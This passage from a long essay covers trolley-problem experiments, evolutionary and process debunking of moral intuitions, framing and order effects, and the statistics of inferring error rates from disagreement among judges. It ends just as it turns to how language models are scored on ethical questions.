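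Personal force, which took its place, is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. In Greene's footbridge experiment, approval hardly depended on whether the agent used his hands or a pole, or on whether the trapdoor's switch was near or far, so neither touch nor distance explains much. Approval differed much more between the pole and the nearby switch.

*Pushing Moral Buttons*, the 2009 paper in which Greene and his colleagues published this research, also reports that personal force, meaning force supplied by the agent's muscles, affected people's judgments only when the agent intended to use the victim as a means. It made no difference when the death was a side effect. This complicates any attempt at debunking, because people's reaction to pushing also depends on the agent's intention, which many philosophers think is morally important.

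Berker objects that the stories differed in more ways than the ones under investigation, and that the team did not test obvious alternatives, such as forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint. The team did ask respondents whether they had accepted the story's assumption that killing the man would certainly save the five, so that it could allow for any doubts. Respondents who doubted this were more likely to condemn the act, and Berker thinks their doubts are a rival explanation of some of the verdicts.

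Later research supports the general finding. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) standardised the wording of 46 dilemmas and confirmed that people's judgments respond to personal force, intention, whether the agent benefits, and whether the victim would have died anyway. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study by Bago and colleagues in which people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice one person in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma.

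It is less clear how personal force has its effect. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that approval could fall because people become more averse to the harm, because they become less concerned about the lives at stake, or both. A debunker who describes the footbridge verdict as an emotional alarm has chosen one of these three explanations, and approval percentages cannot show whether it is the right one.

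### Singer's argument and Berker's objection

Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that people should discount their reaction to the footbridge case. For most of human history, he wrote, people lived in small groups in which violence meant hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. They developed immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence, but not to killing with a railway switch. Singer saw no moral significance in whether someone is killed by a method that was available a million years ago or by one that has existed for only two hundred years.

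Greene argued more broadly in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) that deontological philosophers construct justifications for judgments their emotions have already produced. He compared their theories to confabulation, in which people sincerely invent explanations for behaviour whose real causes they don't know.

Berker thinks it is easy to read several bad arguments into these works. One is that the footbridge verdict is untrustworthy just because it is emotional, but a long philosophical tradition holds that emotions help people notice what matters. Another is that the emotion is a crude shortcut, which has the same problem as Sunstein's account of the footbridge, since the two sides dispute what the right answer is. A third is that the verdict should be dismissed because it is a product of evolution, but evolution presumably also helped produce the thought that five deaths are worse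 than one.

Berker thinks the better argument has the same form as Greene's argument about personal force: the footbridge verdict depends on how personal the harm is, which makes no moral difference, so we should not trust it. Singer and Greene acknowledge that no experiment establishes the moral premise, and Berker's main objection is that once we grant it, the neuroscience contributes nothing. The argument would be equally good if the verdict came from cool reasoning, or if a single mental system produced every moral judgment. He adds that the argument favours utilitarian judgments only if they do not have a similar fault. Opponents of utilitarianism think these judgments do, because they ignore the separateness of persons, which means roughly that a benefit to five people does not compensate the one who dies for it.

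Berker is right about the brain scans, but other parts of the science still contribute something. He accepts that killing with bare hands is not in itself morally different from killing from a distance, but he doubts that so crude a distinction explains why people condemn the push. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the comparison between the pole and the trapdoor is evidence about it. Philosophers could not have answered it by reflecting on their own reactions, since people are often poor at identifying what influences their verdicts.

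The argument also applies to only some of the verdicts. Approval was 28 percentage points higher for the nearby switch, which opened a trapdoor, than for the push by hand. Someone who thinks personal force is irrelevant therefore has reason to distrust the verdicts behind that difference. But 41% of respondents did not approve even of using the switch, which involved no personal force, so the experiment gives no reason to discount their answers.

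Even if someone's verdicts did differ because of personal force, she would not have to start approving of the push, as Singer would like. She could decide that the switch had made killing seem too easy, and condemn both acts. Kahane makes a similar point about Greene's example of distant children in need. Greene doubted that we could justify ignoring them once we learned that we do so only because our ancestors never met such children. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about nearby children. If the explanation discredits the difference in our attitudes, we could remove the difference by caring about neither group.

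### Greene's reply

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, first published in 2014, Greene replied that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism over other moral theories. Blumenthal-Barby, in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, divides Greene's case into two parts. The first is that research on how judgments work gives us reason to be less confident in some of them, such as those influenced by personal force. The second is that research shows where people rely on automatic responses when they ought to reason in a more controlled way.

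The second part answers Berker more directly, because it does not depend on a list of morally irrelevant factors. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in the situations they were designed for. He argues that they are unlikely to work well for problems with which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience, so we should reason through those problems instead. If he is right, it matters whether an intuition is automatic, and psychology can help us find out.

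The principle makes sense for skills that people learn from their mistakes. A driver who has never driven on ice should not trust her habits there, because she formed them on ordinary roads, where different reactions work. With moral judgment, it is harder to say what experience has taught us. Evolution favored reactions that led to more descendants, and a culture may reward those that keep the peace or keep a ruling group in power. Unless we know that this kind of success is correlated with moral truth, we have no reason to trust our reactions to familiar situations more than our reactions to unfamiliar ones.

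It is also unclear whether Frank's problem is unfamiliar, since runaway trains are recent but pushing someone to his death is not. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticizes this notion of unfamiliarity. In any case, controlled reasoning needs premises. A person who concludes in manual mode that Frank should push has relied on a premise such as "each life counts equally", and may have no better support for it than an intuition.

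### How far evolutionary debunking reaches

Singer's explanation about small groups depends on an evolved tendency to react against pushing. The finding that people in 45 countries distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case is consistent with that explanation, but it could also have others. For example, every society may teach its children not to shove people. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that researchers have inferred basic cognitive processes from a universal pattern of this kind without supporting evidence.

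Kahane thinks a debunker need not defend any particular story about adaptation. If a disposition is innate, and nothing that could have produced it tracks moral truth, it does not matter which process produced it. A disposition that spread by random genetic drift would be even easier to debunk, since drift is more like flipping a coin than selection is.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street applied this thought to all evaluative judgments. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, because creatures that valued their own survival and cared for their young left more descendants than creatures that did not. Realists hold that evaluative truths do not depend on our attitudes, and Street asks them how selection is related to those truths. They have two options:

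- There is no relation. Evolution has then pushed our judgments in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of them are probably mistaken.
- Selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it a poor one, because we can explain why caring for children helped people to reproduce without supposing that it was also good.

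Street concludes that we should reject realism rather than give up our values. Her constructivism holds that the truth about value depends on our attitudes, which would explain why the two are related. Richard Joyce, who developed a similar argument independently, thinks that in making moral judgments we claim to state truths that hold whatever our attitudes are. He therefore concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, although we might keep them as useful fictions.

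This argument gives little help to an evaluator who hoped to discredit only the footbridge verdict. Singer believed that utilitarianism escapes it, because evolution favours concern for relatives and for those who reciprocate, not concern for everyone. Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count every blade in the world. This would make him more consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for our families, extending that concern to strangers does not give it a better foundation. Utilitarians also need the belief that pain is bad, which has an obvious evolutionary explanation.

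Kahane considers a way to limit the damage from evolutionary debunking. Moral beliefs vary between cultures and periods in ways that differences in factual belief do not fully explain, so evolution can hardly account for all of them directly. We might therefore reduce our confidence in each belief according to how much evolution influenced it. This would bring back selective debunking, but he doubts that it would leave us with utilitarianism.

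The argument also needs the metaethical premise that there is a moral truth, because otherwise it makes no sense to ask whether a reaction tracks it. According to Kahane, people who use evolution against particular moral views usually overlook this, and their arguments have force only against opponents who accept attitude-independent moral truths. Two people could agree on how the aversion to pushing evolved and how much it influences the verdict, but disagree about whether this discredits the verdict, because one is a realist and the other is not.

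Even the causal premise may not be purely scientific. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with those of a competent mathematician. If she believes a theorem because she has understood the proof, explaining her belief only by her genes and upbringing leaves out something important. A purely empirical explanation of moral beliefs would be incomplete in the same way if people sometimes form them because they recognise good moral reasons. Anyone who claims that evolution fully explains a belief, with no such recognition involved, is therefore taking a side on whether such recognition ever occurs.

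Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that to show evolution has probably misled us about morality, we would need some idea of what is actually right to compare with what evolution led us to believe. If we may use none of our moral beliefs, we cannot tell whether the two differ. The debunker can then say only that we have no independent proof that our moral beliefs are reliable, and we lack such proof for our senses too.

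### Rini's regress and Nichols's processes

Regina Rini's *Debunking Debunking* (2016) turned this need for moral premises into a general objection to using psychology to discredit some moral judgments but not others. To say that a psychological process fails to track moral truth, a debunker has to make a moral judgment, such as Greene's judgment that personal force is irrelevant. That judgment also comes from a psychological process, and we can ask whether that process is reliable. Any answer will rest on another moral judgment, which raises the same question. Berker had made a similar point in a footnote, where he imagined researchers scanning people as they judged a factor irrelevant, then scanning them again as they judged whether that judgment was sound.

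A debunker can stop the regress by simply trusting some moral judgment, but the defender of the footbridge verdict could likewise trust her judgment about Frank.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that psychology could replace moral argument, but less so for someone who wants to persuade a particular opponent. If a woman condemns the push and also believes that personal force is irrelevant, a critic can appeal to that belief without proving that its origins are sound. She could ask for proof, but she would then be questioning something she accepts. This argument works only on people who share the premise.

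In *Process Debunking and Ethics* (2014), Shaun Nichols defended process debunking, which might avoid moral premises. It rejects a belief because the belief came from an epistemically defective process, such as wishful thinking. Nichols distinguished this from best-explanation debunking, which rejects a belief because we can explain why people hold it without supposing that it is true.

Nichols preferred process debunking, and the example of tomorrow's sunrise suggests why. Our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is justified, even though past sunrises fully explain it and tomorrow's sunrise plays no part. By contrast, if a man believes his lottery ticket will win because he badly wants the money, we can criticise how he formed the belief before the draw.

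This avoids Rini's regress if we can recognise the defect without making a moral judgment. Wishful thinking is a fault in beliefs about lotteries, illnesses and wars, and we learned this without relying on ethics. But the aversion to personal force is not obviously a defect of this kind. Calling it a defect because it responds to an irrelevant factor would bring back the moral premise, and doing so because it is emotional would rely on an argument that Berker had already rejected.

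### Checking moral judgment like an instrument

Robert Cummins explained in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998) why it is hard to show whether intuitions are reliable. Before we trust an instrument, we calibrate it by comparing its readings with something we know in another way. People who doubted Galileo's telescope could point it at a distant object on Earth and then go and look. To calibrate intuitions about right and wrong, we would need to know what is right without relying on intuition, and Cummins argued that if we knew that, we would no longer need the intuitions.

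The demand for calibration may be too strong. Nobody can calibrate all of perception without using perception, yet few people conclude that they should distrust their eyes. A lack of calibration therefore does not show that moral judgment is unreliable, but it does mean that an evaluator cannot calculate an error rate for verdicts on Frank, as one could for a thermometer.

We can sometimes tell that an instrument is faulty without knowing the true reading, for example when a thermometer's glass has cracked. An evaluator might look for similar faults in moral judgments, and false factual beliefs are the clearest example. In the story, the man's body is certain to stop the train. If a respondent condemns the push only because she thinks it would fail, the evaluator can show that her reason is mistaken without deciding whether Frank may push. To do this, the evaluator needs the epistemic norm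 that a false premise does not support a conclusion, and evidence that her verdict depended on that premise.

Haste is harder to assess. Researchers can time an answer, but a quick answer need not be a bad one. In the 2001 experiments, the quick answers that distorted the averages included rejections of the architect's plan to kill his boss, and hardly anyone would call those rejections mistaken. We can check people's sums, so we know that they make more mistakes at arithmetic when hurried. To say the same of moral judgment, we have to assume that hurry has a similar effect where we cannot check the answers. The assumption is safest when there is evidence of haste besides the speed of the answer, as when a respondent skips the sentence that mentions the five people on the track.

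Berker describes what he considers the best case for using neuroscience to calibrate moral intuitions. He imagines that a brain region is active whenever people make a certain obvious mistake in logic, and also when they have a certain moral intuition. In his example, the intuition is that infanticide is wrong, and we obviously would not start killing babies because of this finding. If we also found the same logical mistake in the intuition itself, we should reject the intuition. But our reason would be the mistake, which we can recognise without brain imaging.

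Self-interest and partiality fall in between. Kahane mentions a doting mother who would find anything her son did admirable. Her opinion does not vary with what he does, so it cannot track anything about his conduct. This criticism assumes only that some things he might do are more admirable than others. The same criticism applies to a juror who votes as he was bribed to, whatever the evidence.

It is different if a respondent would let Frank push a stranger only when her own brother is among the five. Her verdict varies with a feature of the case, but whether it is biased depends on whether family ties can justify killing a stranger. An evaluator needs a moral premise to decide that. The respondent may be willing to supply the premise herself if she thinks nobody else's brother would justify the push.

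These criticisms rely on norms about what people ought to believe, and facts about how people form beliefs do not establish those norms. Kahane considers the possibility that a sweeping evolutionary argument would also discredit epistemic norms and so undermine itself. The norms are still useful for criticizing ordinary defects, because people who disagree about Frank usually share them. Both sides can agree that a respondent who expected the push to fail had a bad reason for condemning it. When she learns that it would succeed, she loses that reason but still has to decide whether Frank may push.

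## What consistency and agreement show when the right answer is unknown

An evaluator who has no answer key for moral questions can still compare verdicts with one another. A consistency test compares the answers of a single judge, meaning anyone who gives verdicts. Such a test can prove that some answers are wrong, and set a minimum on how many, without showing which ones.

### How many errors an inconsistency proves

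Suppose a woman judges whether an act is permissible in each case of 100 pairs. The two cases in each pair are morally equivalent, and the same answer, yes or no, is correct for both. She gives opposite verdicts in 20 pairs and matching verdicts in the other 80.

Exactly one verdict is wrong in each of the 20 split pairs, which makes 20 errors. In each of the 80 matching pairs, her verdicts are either both right or both wrong, so these pairs contain between 0 and 160 errors. Between 20 and 180 of her 200 answers are therefore wrong, an error rate of 10% to 90%.

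If she had given the opposite answer to every question, she would have split the same 20 pairs, so an evaluator cannot use the test to distinguish her from someone who disagrees with her about everything. An evaluator learns more about the number of wrong answers from an inconsistent judge than from a consistent one. Someone who split all 100 pairs would have exactly 100 wrong answers, whereas someone who split none could have none wrong or all 200.

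Because there is no broad consensus about which moral claims are true, Demaree-Cotton (2016) looks to inconsistency in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* A person who believes both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them.

Similar arithmetic applies to disagreement between people. If the footbridge case has one right answer, then either 11% or 89% of Hauser and colleagues' respondents got it wrong. If a group divides 51 to 49, as Awad and colleagues' participants did on average across countries, about half of its verdicts are wrong whichever answer is right. The evaluator then knows the error rate almost exactly but does not know who made the errors. A relativist would reject this calculation if the respondents belonged to groups with different moral agreements, since there might then be no single right answer for all of them.

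### Which cases count as alike

The conclusion that the woman made at least 20 errors depends on the invariance principle, which requires the same verdict for cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect. Hardly anyone rejects this principle, but any two cases differ in some way, so it can't show that verdicts are inconsistent without a further premise about which differences are morally irrelevant.

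Psychologists call a feature of how a story is presented a frame. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that calling a feature a mere frame assumes it is morally irrelevant, which is a normative assumption. She also notes that a person can say, without logical contradiction, that turning the trolley is wrong when the story is worded as killing one man but not wrong when it is worded as saving five. The verdicts conflict only if the difference in wording doesn't matter morally.

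Some premises of this kind are almost indisputable. In one of Demaree-Cotton's examples, the only change is that someone describes the scenario in a Scottish accent, which obviously cannot affect whether the act is wrong. Other premises are disputed, such as the premise that a moral obligation is the same whether the story is about you or someone else. Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich used a story in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 53% said that a man called Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19% said so when the story was about "you". Philosophers shifted in the opposite direction, from 9% for Jim to 36% for "you".

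The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects discredit many moral intuitions, treats the agent's identity as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton is sceptical because readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities but nothing about Jim's. If she is right, a reader could judge the two versions differently without making a mistake.

The diverted trolley and the footbridge are the best-known pair of cases whose equivalence is disputed. Among Hauser and colleagues' respondents, 89% judged it permissible for Denise to divert the trolley, and 11% judged it permissible for Frank to push the man off the footbridge. Suppose equal numbers of people judge each case and divide in the same way. Someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters will regard the two acts as both permissible or both forbidden, and will count half of all the verdicts as wrong in either case.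 Someone who accepts the principle of double effect will think the cases differ in a way that matters and that the majority is right about each, and will count only 11% of the verdicts as wrong. The two evaluators have the same data but disagree about the error rate because they disagree about ethics.

### Bias and noise

Many judgments are matters of degree, such as how long a prison sentence should be. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, divides error in these judgments into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter of the answers. It illustrates the difference with the back of a shooting target, where the holes show how widely the shots are scattered but not how close they came to the bull's-eye.

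The two components combine in a simple equation:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the answers and the true value. Bias is the difference between the average answer and the true value, and noise is the standard deviation of the answers, so noise² is their variance. The equation holds because each error is the bias plus the difference between that answer and the average answer. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero over all the answers because the differences from the average add up to zero.

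Suppose that five courtroom judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. Their average is 6 and their variance is 8, whatever the right sentence is. The total error depends on the right sentence, as do the effects of making the judges agree:

| Sentences (years) | Right sentence | Bias² | Noise² | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 12 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
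| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 12 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The total error is never less than the variance, so an evaluator who knows only the sentences can be sure the error is at least 8. This minimum corresponds to the woman's 20 wrong answers. Eliminating noise reduces the error if the average sentence stays the same, as in the third row. But if the right sentence was 6 years, a guideline that made every judge choose 2 years would double the error.

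All of this assumes that there is a correct prison sentence. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) quotes a warning from *Noise* that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error depends on a true value. If justice permits anything from 2 to 10 years, none of the five judges has made an error. We might still object that two people who committed the same crime should not serve such different terms. That objection doesn't require a true value, but it relies on the invariance principle, and therefore on a view about fairness.

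When the law supplies a right answer, disagreement between judges can reveal a great deal of error. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum decisions in which chance determined which judge heard each case. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. If their caseloads were alike and each applicant either qualified or did not, the two judges' error rates add up to at least 83 percentage points, whatever proportion qualified. For example, if only 5% qualified, the lenient judge was wrong in at least 83% of cases, and if 88% qualified, the strict judge was wrong at least that often. An evaluator could calculate this minimum without reading the case files, but would have to read them to find out which judge made more errors.

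### From agreement to accuracy

When judges show little noise, it is tempting to conclude that they are right. In the simplest version of this inference, two judges answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Each has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a question does not make the other's more or less likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

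Probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80% of the time, they are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. They would agree just as often if each were right only 20% of the time. An evaluator who observes this rate of agreement can therefore infer 80% accuracy only by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

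The assumption that judges are not systematically wrong is usually safe for doctors who read X-rays, because we can compare their earlier diagnoses with what surgeons later found. For moral judgment, this assumption is part of what debunkers dispute. An evaluator could defend it by arguing that careful people are unlikely to be systematically wrong about right and wrong, but this is an argument about moral knowledge, and the agreement rate cannot replace it.

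The assumption of independence matters just as much. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) stresses that the correlation between two judges' errors is separate from their error rates. If c is the covariance of their errors, the probability of agreement becomes p² + (1 − p)² + 2c. An agreement rate of 0.68 then fits both two independent judges with 80% accuracy and two judges who are right half the time, with c equal to 0.09. The second pair might have learned the same mistaken rule from the same teacher.

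Adding judges helps with some of this. If three judges make independent errors, how often each pair agrees is enough to work out how far each judge's accuracy is from chance, even if the judges are not equally good. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that, under independence assumptions, its accuracy estimates for a group of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) approach the true values as the data grow. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses logical constraints. If two categories cannot overlap and the classifiers' answers place an item in both, at least one classifier is wrong. On four real data sets, the method's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

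That is a good reason to trust the method for tasks like those, but the researchers could test it only because they had the right answers to check against. Nobody has such answers for the footbridge case. The constraints are also harder to supply in ethics. Logic rules out an act being both permissible and impermissible, but it allows different verdicts for Denise and Frank.

#### Condorcet's jury theorem

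In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the right one of two options, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

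Applying this theorem directly to the 89% who rejected Frank's shove would be a mistake. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. An expressivist or a relativist may not accept that assumption. In a 2016 paper with the same title, they add that the theorem's two other premises are hard to satisfy together. Voters who read the same misleading evidence tend to err together, so their errors are not independent. We can restore independence by considering only occasions on which they had that evidence, but on those occasions they may not be more likely to be right than wrong.

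#### Dawid and Skene's method

Statisticians have a more refined way of extracting a probable truth from disagreement. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain mistakes. Their model gives every item one true category that nobody observes. It also gives every judge a table of error rates, which records how often that judge chooses each answer for each true category. A common way to apply the method is:

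1. Make a first guess at the true categories, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's answers with the guesses to estimate that judge's error rates.
3. Estimate the true categories again, giving more weight to judges who now seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method can therefore overrule a majority of careless judges, which Condorcet's theorem does not do. But *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that it still assumes the judges' errors are independent given the true category. It also faces the same ambiguity as two judges who agree 68% of the time, because swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit the answers equally well. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) avoids this by starting the calculation from error rates that favour correct answers, which it describes as encoding a belief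 about the judges.

The method also assigns every item a single true category, whether or not the item has one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that the method erases the spread of opinion that some researchers want to preserve when they crowdsource labels. If a question about Frank had different correct answers for people with different standards, the method would rate some of those people as unreliable.

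#### A bias that everyone shares

Neither Condorcet's jury theorem nor Dawid and Skene's model protects an evaluator against a mistake that all the judges make. Suppose two judges answer 100 questions. On 20 of them, both respond to some irrelevant feature and give the same wrong answer. On the remaining 80, each has an independent 90% chance of being right.

The two judges agree on all 20 distorted questions and can be expected to agree on 82% of the other 80, or about 86% overall. An evaluator who assumes that the judges are independent and better than chance would calculate that each is right about 92% of the time, but each is right only 72% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help, because the majority would almost certainly be right about the 80 questions but still wrong about the 20.

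If personal force is morally irrelevant, as Greene believes, people who reject the push because of it would agree with one another because they made the same mistake. If it is relevant, they might agree because they are all sensitive to something important. The rate of agreement would be the same in both cases.

### Framing effects

Psychologists have run many consistency tests on people, usually by rewording a story without changing its facts. In the standard example, Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem (1981), participants choose between a safe programme and a risky one to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% favoured the safe programme when told that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die.

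*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. The experiments compared positive with negative descriptions, such as lives saved with lives lost. When each description went to a different group, the groups differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50). When the same people received both descriptions, the average effect was 0.67, but the two figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

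The published studies probably overstate the effect. Small studies with weak results were unusually rare, and many results fell just inside the conventional limit for statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals had left out weaker results. When McDonald and colleagues used a statistical procedure to fill in 93 results that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22, which is small but still clearly above zero.

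The result is also less general than the number of articles suggests. Of the 243 effects in one of the team's comparisons, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded Tversky and Kahneman's experiment from her review because it asked people which programme they favoured, not which was morally right. The two programmes would also save the same number of people on average, 200, since the risky one offered a one-third chance of saving all 600. If neither choice is morally better, someone who switches between them has been swayed by the wording but need not have made a false moral judgment.

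The two descriptions may not be equivalent. David Mandel has argued that participants may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The safe programme would then be better under the first description than the second. McDonald and colleagues reply that this objection has to be assessed case by case, and that framing effects still reveal unreliability wherever the descriptions are equivalent.

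They also hold that psychology can show a process to be unreliable, to the extent that it responds to factors both sides consider irrelevant, but can never show it to be reliable, because calling a process reliable is a normative claim. The example of the 100 pairs gives a simpler reason for the same asymmetry, since at least one answer in a split pair must be wrong, but matching answers could both be wrong.

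### Whether the effects are too small to matter

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires framing effects large enough to make moral intuitions unreliable, and Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that they are not that large. In one of her examples, an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants read versions of a story in which Nick lies about a defect in the car he is selling to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie as worse if told to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference of 22 percentage points as the chance that the order determined a given participant's answer, which leaves a 78% chance that it did not.

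Across the studies Demaree-Cotton reviewed, this second figure averaged 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% reliability is probably enough to give a belief some initial justification, and that Sinnott-Armstrong had not shown otherwise.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not measure the proportion of individuals who would change their minds. They are right, because people can change their answers in opposite directions. In Haidt and Baron's experiment, the percentages are consistent with anywhere from 22% to 46% of people giving a different answer if the order were reversed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers must test the same people under both frames to measure the effect properly. They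 did this for four types of frame and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

A more basic problem is that a stable answer can be wrong. If 20% of people reverse their verdict when the frame changes, each of them is wrong in one of the two frames, which guarantees errors in only 10% of all verdicts. The remaining 80% may be right both times or wrong both times. So Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80% measures stability, and the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, as it could for the woman with 100 pairs.

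In one of the studies in her review, Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues found that 46% or 48% of participants considered pushing the man off the footbridge acceptable, depending on the order of the cases. The difference was not significant, so by her method the verdicts were close to perfectly reliable. But if the question has one right answer, about half of the verdicts were wrong.

This does not make Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing succeed. To establish an error rate of 45% from reversals alone, he would need nine people in ten to reverse their verdicts. The largest difference in Demaree-Cotton's review was 40 percentage points, in a study with only 25 people in each condition. She also gives reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory, where people often hold firm views about what they are judging. For example, a change of wording is unlikely to alter anyone's judgment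 that torturing a child is wrong. She is therefore justified in saying that framing effects have not shown moral intuitions to be generally unreliable, though this does not establish that they are reliable.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Most of these participants had no training in ethics. Some philosophers have replied that the results do not carry over to experts, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this defense by giving moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. All three groups showed order effects of similar size.

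One pair of scenarios contrasted snatching a life vest from someone with failing to hand one over. Among ethicists with doctorates, 38% judged the two equally bad when the snatching came first, and 17% when the failure to help came first. Order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. After reading the scenarios, 62% of those who saw side-effect cases first accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the other cases first.

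Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions under which the effect would disappear. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated a case in which the agent flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar. They also rated another case in which the agent either pushes a man into the boxcar's path or drops him through a trapdoor, depending on the participant. Half of the participants were told to reflect on each case and consider other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

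Participants who saw the switch case first rated it and the push case equally 24% of the time, compared with 45% for those who saw the push case first. The order did not affect philosophers significantly less than other people. Ethics specialists rated the switch case and the other case equally 26% of the time when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, although this comparison included only 99 people. Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but the order affected them as much as it affected everyone else. It also affected philosophers who said they had expertise in these problems or a stable opinion about them.

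The results for wording were similar. In problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when they were described as people saved, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Mandel's explanation accounts for this, because experts would presumably know that the numbers were meant to be exact. However, they did not reproduce their earlier finding about double effect. The share of philosophers who accepted the doctrine was 59% when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second, with no reliable difference between the two.

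These experiments do not depend on whether the push and the switch are morally equivalent. Their only premise about moral relevance is that reading order cannot change whether the two acts are equally bad, which both sides of that dispute can accept. The experiment cannot show whether one act is worse than the other. If one is, roughly 35% of participants are wrong, and if neither is, roughly 65% are. These figures assume that equal ratings express the view that the acts are equally bad, and that about the same number of people saw each order.

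An order effect can be rational. Someone who reads about the push first may then notice that diverting the boxcar also kills a man, and this may improve her verdict on the switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open the possibility that the effects have a rational explanation. Even if they do, people who gave opposite answers about the same act cannot all be right, but the evaluator should check what each of them had noticed before blaming anyone's reasoning.

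The order of the cases changed some verdicts much more than others. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of the switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of the push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. The steadier verdict is not necessarily more trustworthy. If personal force distorts people's judgment, it does so whether they read about the push first or second, so an evaluator should expect a steady verdict even then.

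## Scoring language models against people's answers

Most researchers who evaluate language models on ethical questions compare the models' verdicts with reference answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 52 did this, using answers from sources such as experts or crowdworkers. Some papers used more than one kind of test. In 28, researchers tested whether a model's verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Only 10 asked whether the verdicts were reasonable, meaning that they fell within an acceptable range. Even that figure may be an overcount, since *Beyond Verdicts* later describes the question of an acceptable range as "still untouched".

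### Predicting a judgment and deriving one

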